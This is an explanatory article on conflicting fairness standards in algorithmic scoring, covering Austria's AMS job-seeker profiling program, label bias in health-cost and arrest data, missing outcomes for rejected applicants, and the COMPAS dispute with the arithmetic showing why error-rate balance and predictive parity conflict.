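# Matching Past Outcomes or Correcting Them: Conflicting Standards of Fairness in Algorithmic Decisions

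## What it means to match past outcomes or to correct them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer-aided decisions treat groups of people justly. Most of the systems studied produce scores that employers, lenders, courts and welfare offices use to estimate how likely someone is to do a job well, repay a loan, commit another offence or find work. Developers build these scores from records of earlier cases. People who examine the same system often disagree about whether it is fair. Some consider it fair because its scores match what happened to each group in the past, while others consider this match unfair because past outcomes reflect past discrimination, and they want the system to correct for it.

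In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a program that would sort job seekers into three groups by their estimated chance of finding work. People with high chances would get little support, because the service expected them to manage alone. People with low chances would go to outside advice centres, and most of the money for training and subsidies would go to the group in between. The developer published one of the formulas behind the estimates. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a 2020 analysis of the program's documents, reports that this formula contained a weight of −0.14 for being female. The formula was a logistic regression, which adds up weights and converts the sum into a probability, so this small weight would lower a 54% chance to about 50.5%. The formula also made a deduction for care duties, but only for women.

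The service defended these deductions as accurate. Its chairman, Herbert Buchinger, wrote in AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter answering questions from Austria's ombud for equal treatment, that women had found work less often than men in most circumstances and that care duties had affected women's employment but not men's. He concluded that the forecasts followed people's real chances as closely as possible. Johannes Kopf, who sat on the board with him, said that the program took account of reality but "logically it cannot discriminate itself", a claim that the Austrian Academy of Sciences quotes and disputes. Kocher (2021), as labour minister, similarly told parliament that a probability cannot discriminate and can only point to discrimination that already exists in the labour market.

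In *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2019) called the program discriminatory because the same weights could place a woman in a lower group than a man with the same experience and qualifications. Both sides accepted that women fared worse in the Austrian labour market and that the scores reflected this, but they disagreed about whether a public office may act on such a score. A lower score did not necessarily mean less support for a woman, since it could move her from the high group, where she would get little, into the middle group, where most of the money went. According to AMS, women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in both of the others.

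### Building a score and using it

A scoring system starts with past cases. Synthesis Forschung, the company that built the Austrian program, used the employment histories of 1.2 million AMS clients. It had each client's characteristics, such as age, sex, citizenship, education, health, care duties and earlier jobs. It also needed to know how each case had turned out, and for that a developer has to settle for what an office has recorded. The main Austrian measure was whether the person spent at least 90 of the next 210 days in unsubsidised work.

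That measure is the recorded outcome, the data's record of what happened to a person. It stands in for the true outcome, which the data may not contain. For example, an employer may use supervisors' ratings to stand in for the quality of people's work, and a court may use arrests to stand in for offences. The AMS wanted to know who needed help and used spells of employment. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, an audit of the Austrian program, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) concede that it is a simplification to assume that everyone who finds a job needed no support. The data have label bias if the recorded outcome differs from the true one by different amounts in different groups.

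The program then scores the new client. According to Kocher, it finds former clients who had the same combination of characteristics and uses their outcomes to forecast the new client's. About 29,000 such combinations occurred in practice. The service ran 96 separate models because it forecast two outcomes (short-term and medium-term) for four kinds of client at twelve points in a spell of unemployment.

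A score leads to different treatment only once someone sets a threshold. The AMS put anyone with more than a 66% chance on the short-term measure in the high group, and anyone with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days in the next two years in the low group. It based these thresholds on accuracy targets rather than labour-market policy. The AMS explained that it had set them where the forecasts reached the accuracy it wanted, about 80% and 85%, since forecasts get worse for people whose chances lie near the middle. Moving a threshold also changes who is affected by mistakes. If the threshold for the high group is raised, fewer people are wrongly expected to cope alone, but more people get support that they could have done without.

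In some systems the score then triggers the decision automatically, while in others a person sees the score and decides. AMS advisers could overrule the program. When the service compared early versions of the program with the advisers' own estimates, the two agreed in three out of four cases. The advisers tended to be slightly more pessimistic than the software.

### The parties and their stakes

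A developer that sells forecasts can point to their accuracy on past cases. It risks losing the contract and its reputation if the forecasts fail on new cases.

The body that deploys the system is responsible for both its budget and its legal compliance. The AMS wanted the program so that it could avoid paying to train job seekers who would have found work anyway, but the legal risk proved larger. Austria's data protection authority banned the program in August 2020 because it lacked a legal basis, before the AMS had put it into live use, as *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes. A court lifted the ban in September 2025 because advisers kept the final decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). By then the AMS had been required to delete all the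 data, and the project has ended, as the news site VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

The people a system scores can lose the most, such as a job, a loan, a training place or their liberty. But they seldom all share the same interests. When places are scarce, a change that admits one applicant excludes another.

Advocates speak for some of them, as AlgorithmWatch, the digital-rights group epicenter.works and a number of university researchers did in Austria. If advocates succeed in ending a program, what replaces it may be worse. After the Austrian program ended, advisers again assessed job seekers without it, although the employment service's own comparison had found the advisers more pessimistic than the program.

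Regulators include the data protection authority, the courts, and the ombud, who sent the AMS twenty questions. They can act too late, after a system has sorted thousands of people, or act early on grounds that a court rejects, as the Austrian authority did.

### The tests

To test a system, an auditor runs it on past cases with recorded outcomes and counts how often selection and outcome agree. The auditor calculates six rates from this count. In the formulas, Y = 1 means that a person has the recorded outcome, D = 1 means that the system selects or flags the person, and the vertical bar means "given that".

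| Rate | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of a group that has the outcome | P(Y=1) |
| Selection rate | Share of a group that the system selects or flags | P(D=1) |
| Precision | Among those selected or flagged, the share who have the outcome | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1) |
| Hit rate, or true positive rate | Among those who have the outcome, the share selected or flagged | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1) |
| False positive rate | Among those who do not have the outcome, the share wrongly selected or flagged | P(D=1 ∣ Y=0) |
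| False negative rate | Among those who have the outcome, the share that the system misses (one minus the hit rate) | P(D=0 ∣ Y=1) |

A fairness test compares such rates between groups. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018), a review for the European Commission, reports at least 21 definitions of fairness in the literature, but most of the argument is about four of them. Below, G is a person's group, a or b, and R is the person's score.

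**Calibration** requires that, in every group, the fraction of people with score r who have the outcome equals r: P(Y=1 ∣ R=r, G=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ R=r, G=b) = r, for every score r. If the Austrian program gives 100 women and 100 men each a 70% chance of finding work, about 70 of the women and 70 of the men should find it. An auditor needs the recorded outcomes to check this.

**Predictive parity** is a similar requirement applied at a single decision threshold. Precision must be the same in every group: P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, G=b). This criterion also depends on the recorded outcomes. It covers only the people the system selects, so a system can satisfy it while rejecting good candidates from one group far more often than from the other.

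**Error-rate balance**, which many researchers call equalized odds, compares how a system treats people from different groups who had the same outcome. False positive rates must match, P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, G=a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, G=b), and so must false negative rates, P(D=0 ∣ Y=1, G=a) = P(D=0 ∣ Y=1, G=b). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. An auditor needs recorded outcomes to apply either version. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in a survey of the field, point out that the test assumes those outcomes were collected without bias. The same holds for calibration and predictive parity. If supervisors rated one group unfairly low, a system audited against their ratings can still pass all three tests.

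**Demographic parity** requires the same selection rate in every group, P(D=1 ∣ G=a) = P(D=1 ∣ G=b). The formula does not include the outcome Y, so an auditor needs only a list of who was selected and each person's group, and biased ratings cannot distort the result. But without outcomes, an auditor cannot distinguish careful selection from careless selection. Tolan describes a decision maker who picks the most suitable people from one group and fills the other group's share at random. This satisfies parity, but the second group acquires a bad track record that seems to justify treating it worse next time. Conversely, Pessach and Shmueli note that a system that never makes a mistake fails the test if base rates differ.

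### One hiring system, four tests

In a hypothetical example, a firm hires all of its applicants for a trial period, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and supervisors then rate each person as successful or not. The firm later runs a scoring system on the same 2,000 people to see whom it would have selected. Because everyone had a trial, the firm has ratings even for people the system would have rejected, which few real employers have.

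| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People on trial | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded successes | 500 | 300 |
| Selected | 500 | 300 |
| Selected, and a recorded success | 400 | 240 |
| Selected, but not a recorded success | 100 | 60 |
| Turned away, though a recorded success | 100 | 60 |
| Turned away, and not a recorded success | 400 | 640 |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 30% |
| **Precision** | 80% | 80% |
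| **Hit rate** | 80% | 80% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 8.6% |

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, remarks that different stakeholders may invoke different definitions. Here, the firm would cite precision. Four out of five people selected from either group are successes, so a manager has no reason to trust a recruit from group B less than one from group A. The developer would add the hit rate, because a good worker has an 80% chance of being selected whichever group she belongs to. Both could say that the selection rates for the two groups, 50% and 30%, match their recorded success rates.

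An advocate for group B would object to those same two percentages, because half of group A gets a job and less than a third of group B does. US law on disparate impact (a neutral practice that burdens one group more without sufficient justification) has an "80 percent rule", under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's rate is only 60% of group A's.

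The advocate can also cite the false positive rate. Among people whom supervisors did not rate a success, 20% of group A would have got the job anyway, compared with only 8.6% of group B. This mistake benefits the applicant, and its rate is more than twice as high in group A. The system therefore fails error-rate balance, although it passes the weaker test of equal opportunity. An advocate who cites the false positive rate, however, accepts the supervisors' ratings as the measure of who deserved the job. The complaint about selection rates doesn't depend on those ratings, so the advocate can still argue that group B should have had 400 or 500 successes instead of 300.

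The table does not show whether the system is calibrated, because it contains decisions and no scores. If the system issued only two scores, high and low, it would not be calibrated, because 100 of the 500 people with the low score in group A succeeded, compared with 60 of 700 in group B. With a finer scale, it could be calibrated by giving rejected people in group B lower scores on average than those in group A.

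Now suppose that the same counts came from a court. The recorded outcome is rearrest instead of a good rating, and "selected" means flagged as dangerous. The arithmetic is the same, but now group A has reason to complain. One in five of its members who were never rearrested was flagged, compared with fewer than one in eleven in group B, and a defendant can lose his freedom because of a false positive. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, began with a gap of this kind. A higher selection rate is also now a disadvantage rather than an advantage.

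The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are easy to misread in the Austrian program. A positive forecast meant that a person would find work and so would get little help, so a false positive was someone who needed support and went without. Achterhold and colleagues explain that the service has reason to worry about false negatives, because each one uses a support measure on a person who would have managed without it, while job seekers have reason to worry about false positives. The ombud asked how the errors divided between the two. AMS replied that the distinction made no sense for its program, because the 66% threshold could produce only false positives and the middle group received no forecast. It instead reported the program's precision, saying that at least 80 of every 100 people above the threshold found work.

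That answers a question about the forecast, but an unemployed person would want to know what share of the people who failed to find work the program had put in the high group. This share can be calculated however the service defines its groups. Achterhold and colleagues calculated it from records of job seekers under 25 in Vienna, using a reconstruction of the model for young adults. It was 7%, but 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, and precision was only 50%. Young women in these data had found work more often than young men, and the model exaggerated the difference. Women here lost support because their scores were too high, whereas the public dispute had been about scores that were too low for women. The test sample had only about 200 people, all from an age group that the service had said it would place in the middle group whatever their score.

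## How past discrimination enters the recorded outcomes

When an auditor tests a system against recorded outcomes, any flaws in the record affect the test. Past discrimination can affect a record in different ways, and the remedy depends on which one occurred. The outcome may have been measured badly, as when a prejudiced supervisor gives good work a low rating. It may be missing because an earlier decision-maker turned the person away. Or the record may accurately describe a real difference that unjust treatment produced. Better measurement can correct a bad rating, and new data can fill part of a gap, but neither will remove a real difference from an accurate record.

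### Health spending as a measure of illness

The best-documented case of a mismeasured outcome comes from American health care. Health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these programs are expensive, health systems rely on commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, drawing on its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records.

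The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the program, and the software referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker patients generally receive more care and the program was partly meant to save money.

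The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the score's calibration against recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers then compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

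Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A patient may receive less treatment than her illness calls for because she can't get time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors, or because her doctor underestimates her pain. Her insurer then pays less, the algorithm predicts low costs for patients like her, and the program selects someone healthier instead. This can happen even if every recorded number is accurate. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap.

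To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is an ideal, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained new models on part of the hospital's data, using the same kind of inputs and the same training method but a different outcome for each model to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7%, nearly double the first share, when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

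Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but trained the algorithm to predict an index combining cost and health instead of future cost alone. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. They measured this reduction on stored data, and in 2019 hospitals were not yet using the new version.

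The new index can also miss illness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on biased data and the EU's AI law, lists underdiagnosis as a common distortion in medical data and attributes it to poor care and barriers to access. The same barriers lowered Black patients' spending. If they also hid some Black patients' illnesses, the true gap in health was wider than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

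### Arrest as a measure of offending

Rearrests, which stand in for new offences in court risk scores, depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. Speeding is a good test of how policing affects such records, because a phone can record the behaviour itself. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida and found that police were 24% to 33% more likely to cite a minority driver than a white driver travelling at the same speed. The Ford School of Public Policy's summary of the research, *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), reports no discernible difference in speeding between the groups. A score trained on these citations would wrongly predict that minority drivers speed more.

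Many researchers accept that arrests for drug and traffic offences are biased in this way, so they test risk scores only against arrests for violent crimes, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether that solves the problem. It calculated how often police made an arrest in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender.

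| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For these crimes, police arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders. Much of the gap came from where the crimes occurred. In Memphis, where 89% of the people reported for simple assault were Black, 26% of assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57% were Black, 54% did. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but about half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders occurred in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with white offenders.

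Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot tell from the data which is right. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who have learned to distrust the police may cooperate less. Police forces may also record incidents differently. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the apparent effect of race depended on which cases they included. White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black.

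If police fail to make an arrest in more assaults in places like Memphis, a risk score trained on rearrests will underestimate how often people there reoffend, and correcting the record would raise the estimated risk of many Black defendants. This applies only to crimes the police know about. In 2019 victims reported about two in five violent victimizations to police, so the pattern across all violent crime remains uncertain.

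*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reaches a different view using the data behind COMPAS. It estimates that recorded reoffending was 12% to 19% higher among Black defendants than among otherwise similar white defendants, depending on the method, and attributes the gap largely to biased arrests. The estimate depends on which traits are used to judge defendants similar, and the paper calls the link to arrest bias a strong indication rather than conclusive proof. The two findings need not conflict, because general rearrest includes the drug and traffic offences for which police seek out offenders. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) similarly concludes that the bias is very hard to measure and depends heavily on the crime and the place. It also describes a common defence of these tools, which is that any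 two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. This defence assumes that arrests accurately reflect offending, but two people with three arrests each may have committed very different numbers of offences.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) argue in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding neighbourhood to a model can improve its predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of crime. Suppose that two people have the same number of past arrests, but one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because an offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little influence on crime itself, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again because the neighbourhood remains heavily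 policed.

Under their general rule, the developer of a linear model should leave out a possible extra input Z if, on average among people with the same existing inputs X, Z goes up with the recorded outcome Y and down with the true outcome T, or the reverse. In that case, Cov(Y, Z ∣ X) and Cov(T, Z ∣ X) have opposite signs. The developer can calculate the first covariance, but the second requires knowledge of T. When the researchers tried the rule on 25,918 felony arrests, they had to simulate the offences, and whether including neighbourhood helped depended on the link they assumed between neighbourhood and crime.

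Health data allow a more direct check, because they contain measures of illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending, race, sex and age. At every program size tested, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. Both models learned from the same distorted outcome, but past spending brought more of the distortion into the larger one.

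### Outcomes missing for people turned away

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends to her. Refused applicants have no recorded outcome, so most drop out of the data when a developer later trains a score on the bank's files. If loan officers refused good applicants from one group out of prejudice, the files contain no repayments that would expose the mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples in hiring, medical testing, child welfare, student placement, policing and financial auditing. In medical testing, a hospital has no result for a patient whose doctor never ordered the test.

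*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses personal credit applications to the Australian lender CommBank, where default within five months is visible only if the bank approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms. The researchers wanted to compare ways of estimating the missing outcomes but had no true outcomes to check the estimates against. They therefore generated artificial funding decisions and defaults, hid the outcomes of applicants marked as refused, and tested each method against the hidden outcomes. The comparison led them to stress that developers have to deal with missing outcomes both when building a model and when evaluating it. A model tested only on funded applicants may perform differently on everyone who applies.

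Missing outcomes can make a rejected group look better than it is, as well as worse. If loan officers accepted only the strongest applicants from a group, those few will repay unusually well, and a developer who treats them as typical will overestimate how well the rest would repay. If officers instead relied on something they did not write down, such as an impression from an interview, the bias could go either way. The effect of missing outcomes on the scores is therefore hard to measure, even though the missing outcomes themselves are easy to count.

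### Accurate records of unequal conditions

In other cases the record is complete and correct, but discrimination happened earlier. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe such a case in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. An employer refuses to hire a person with a disability. She earns less, finds it harder to keep up with a loan and defaults. The bank correctly records the default. A score trained on such records will rate similar applicants as worse risks, and the rating will be accurate as long as employers keep discriminating. A lender satisfies equal opportunity if it approves equal shares of the disabled and non-disabled people who would repay, but this test does not account for the discrimination that left fewer disabled people able to repay.

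*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at the same interest rate. A default is an event, unlike a supervisor's opinion, so a prejudiced observer has less room to distort it. The audit does not establish why the rates differed. Obermeyer and colleagues note that credit scores predict outcomes related to income and so absorb existing disparities in employment and pay. This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. The default rates also come only from borrowers who received loans, so they may be accurate for those borrowers but do not cover applicants the lender refused.

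Whether a record has label bias depends on what it is supposed to measure. Insurance claims are a good record of what a hospital charged but a poor measure of how ill people were. The Austrian employment records correctly showed that women had found work less often, but they may not have shown who needed help.

Kusner and Loftus propose estimating what repayment would have been without discrimination by using a causal model, a diagram of which factors influence which others. But many different causal models can produce exactly the same data, so a modeller who wants to remove the effect of job discrimination has to use experiments or expert knowledge to judge how large it is, and state the assumptions openly. Even a perfect estimate would describe how borrowers would have fared in a fairer labour market, not in the actual one where the bank lends.

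### The hiring example with faulty ratings

In the hiring example, supervisors rated 300 of group B's 1,000 recruits as successes and 700 as failures. Suppose that 210 of those 700 had done good work but supervisors marked them down. Suppose also that the same share of recorded failures was wrong among people the system would select as among people it would reject, and that the ratings of group A were correct. Then 18 of the 60 recorded failures among those selected were really successes, as were 192 of the 640 among those rejected.

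| | Group A | Group B, by the ratings | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 500 | 300 | 510 |
| Selected | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Selected, and a success | 400 | 240 | 258 |
| Turned away, though a success | 100 | 60 | 252 |
| **Precision** | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| **Hit rate** | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Neither of the two findings in the firm's favour, equal precision and equal hit rates, holds for the true outcomes. A good worker still has an 80% chance of selection in group A, but only about an even chance in group B. Precision is now higher in group B, which means that its members had to be better than group A's to be selected. The developer's remaining argument was that selection rates of 50% and 30% matched the groups' success rates, but the true success rates are 50% and 51%.

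No one could detect this from the firm's files, because a firm whose supervisors had rated everyone correctly could have exactly the same spreadsheet, with the same 300 successes in group B and the same scores. Hiring another 10,000 people under the same supervisors would only let the firm measure the faulty rate more precisely.

Without new evidence, the firm can still work out how much the hit rate depends on its assumptions about the errors. If 10% of the recorded failures, instead of 30%, were true successes that supervisors had marked down, group B would have 370 true successes and a hit rate of 66%. The assumption that the errors were evenly spread matters less. With 210 errors, the hit rate is 47% if all of them fell on rejected people and 59% if as many as possible fell on selected ones, both far below 80%. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to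 Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, develop a formal version of this exercise. Their models include the process that turns true outcomes into recorded ones. The models improve accuracy when a developer has good outside knowledge of that process. Otherwise, they show only how far the predictions move under different assumptions.

### Evidence from outside the record

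The most useful evidence is usually a second measure that doesn't share the first one's faults. Blood tests provided this check on health spending, and location data provided it for speeding tickets. The firm could count finished work, or ask outsiders to grade samples without names. The second measure doesn't have to cover everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true outcomes for a small subset if collecting them for everyone would cost too much. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the health data, were enough to identify which of three outcomes produced the least bias, but those patients' files already contained measures of illness. A new measure can also repeat the old fault. For example, adding police intelligence to arrest data may bring in the same prejudice again.

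Sometimes an auditor can test the decision-makers directly. Kusner and Loftus describe an experiment in which health-care professionals receive two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. If their treatment recommendations differ, the name caused the difference. The firm could likewise give supervisors identical work under different names. Such tests tend to underestimate discrimination because few aspects of a person's background can be changed as easily as a name.

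Random assignment can fill in some of the missing outcomes. If a bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random, strict and lenient officers see similar applicants. The additional loans that lenient officers make then show how some of the people strict officers refused would have repaid. The bank can learn how applicants whom every officer would refuse would repay only if it approves a few of them at random and accepts the losses.

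The firm could also assign recruits to supervisors at random. If group B succeeded 50% of the time under some supervisors and 30% under others, the supervisors would have to be part of the reason. They might have graded the same work differently, or some might have trained and treated group B so badly that its members did worse. A trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite shows why the second possibility matters. Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors, so the doctor affected the care patients received as well as what was recorded. The firm could correct unfair grading by rating the work again, but if supervisors had held people back, the low ratings would be accurate and the firm would have to change how it treats its recruits.

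## Why the tests conflict: the COMPAS dispute and the arithmetic behind it

Even when the data on past outcomes are faultless, a system can pass one fairness test and fail another. Researchers worked out why during a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analysed the same data and rejected the claim. The two sides had applied different tests, and within a year several groups of researchers had proved that no realistic score can pass both when the groups being compared have different base rates of reoffending.

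### The data and the two verdicts

Broward County mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested the score. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept those of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then searched court and jail records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

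COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as a flag, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies took more interest in them than in low scores. ProPublica's main comparison used 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
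| New arrest within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
| Flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| **Base rate** | 51% | 39% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 59% |
| **New arrests among those rated low** | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its charge on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. When COMPAS was wrong, it tended to overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate that of white defendants.

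Northpointe argued from predictive parity. Among flagged people, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a flag indicated roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, now called equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both sets of findings. COMPAS scores are ranks, so they cannot match a stated probability, but they were roughly calibrated in the sense that people with the same score had new arrests about equally often whatever their race. Precision was also similar for both groups when the flag covered scores above 4 or above any higher cutoff. But error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, it found that false positives were three times as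 common among Black defendants as among white defendants, so the gap did not depend on the lower cutoff that some critics had objected to.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica's arrest records ended in spring 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if the county had scored them by April 2014. It dropped people scored later if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. This added 998 reoffenders. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and precision falls to 55% and 49%. The error rates barely change. The false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect, and the false negative rate stays about the same because COMPAS had flagged the extra reoffenders about as often as the others. ProPublica's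 main finding still holds, but the gap in precision grows from four points to six. Most research on COMPAS, including Chouldechova's, uses the uncorrected counts.

Both sides treated arrest records as the truth about who had reoffended, although police may arrest offenders from different groups at different rates. Chouldechova pointed out that police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest national figures at the time, so some people with no new arrest on record had probably reoffended. The mathematics behind the dispute applies to any recorded outcome, whether or not it is accurate.

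### The equation behind the error rates

Chouldechova showed that unequal error rates follow from equal precision and unequal base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have the outcome is pN, and the system flags a share of them equal to its hit rate, so there are hit rate × pN true positives. Precision is the true positives' share of everyone flagged. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − precision)/precision false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives

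**false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × hit rate**

The three factors multiply to 0.448 for Black defendants in Broward County (1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720) and to 0.235 for white defendants (0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523). Both results match ProPublica's rates.

In the hiring example, precision and the hit rate were 80% in both groups, so only the first factor differs. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% for group B. The firm could not have removed this difference while keeping the other two rates equal. Two groups can share all three rates only if their base rates are equal, or if the system has no false positives or no true positives.

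A developer can still choose which of the three rates will differ between groups. Given the recorded base rates, the equation shows what the third rate would have been for Black defendants if COMPAS had matched the white figures on any two.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, actual | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, actual | 45% | 28% | 63% |
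| Black defendants, same precision and false positive rate as white | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Black defendants, same precision and false negative rate as white | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, same false positive and false negative rates as white | 23% | 48% | 70% |

If COMPAS had kept precision equal and matched the false positive rate, it would have missed about two-thirds of the Black defendants who were later arrested again. If it had matched both error rates, flagged Black defendants would have had a 70% chance of a new arrest, and flagged white defendants a 59% chance. White defendants could then have complained that the court flagged them on weaker grounds. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal precision may be preferable in at least some cases, because keeping it and matching only one error rate reduces a disparity among one set of defendants but may increase it among another. A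 court could make that choice by setting a different cutoff for each group.

The table also shows that base rates do not account for the whole gap, although they made some gap unavoidable if precision was to stay equal. If COMPAS had matched its precision and hit rate for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 38%, about 15 points above the white rate. The actual difference was 21 points, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

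How much such a gap matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If every flag added one year to a sentence, then among people with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve on average about 11 weeks more than white defendants. Chouldechova also checked whether age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge explained the difference. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants' odds of being flagged were 2.6 times those of white defendants before she adjusted for these factors, and 1.7 times afterwards.

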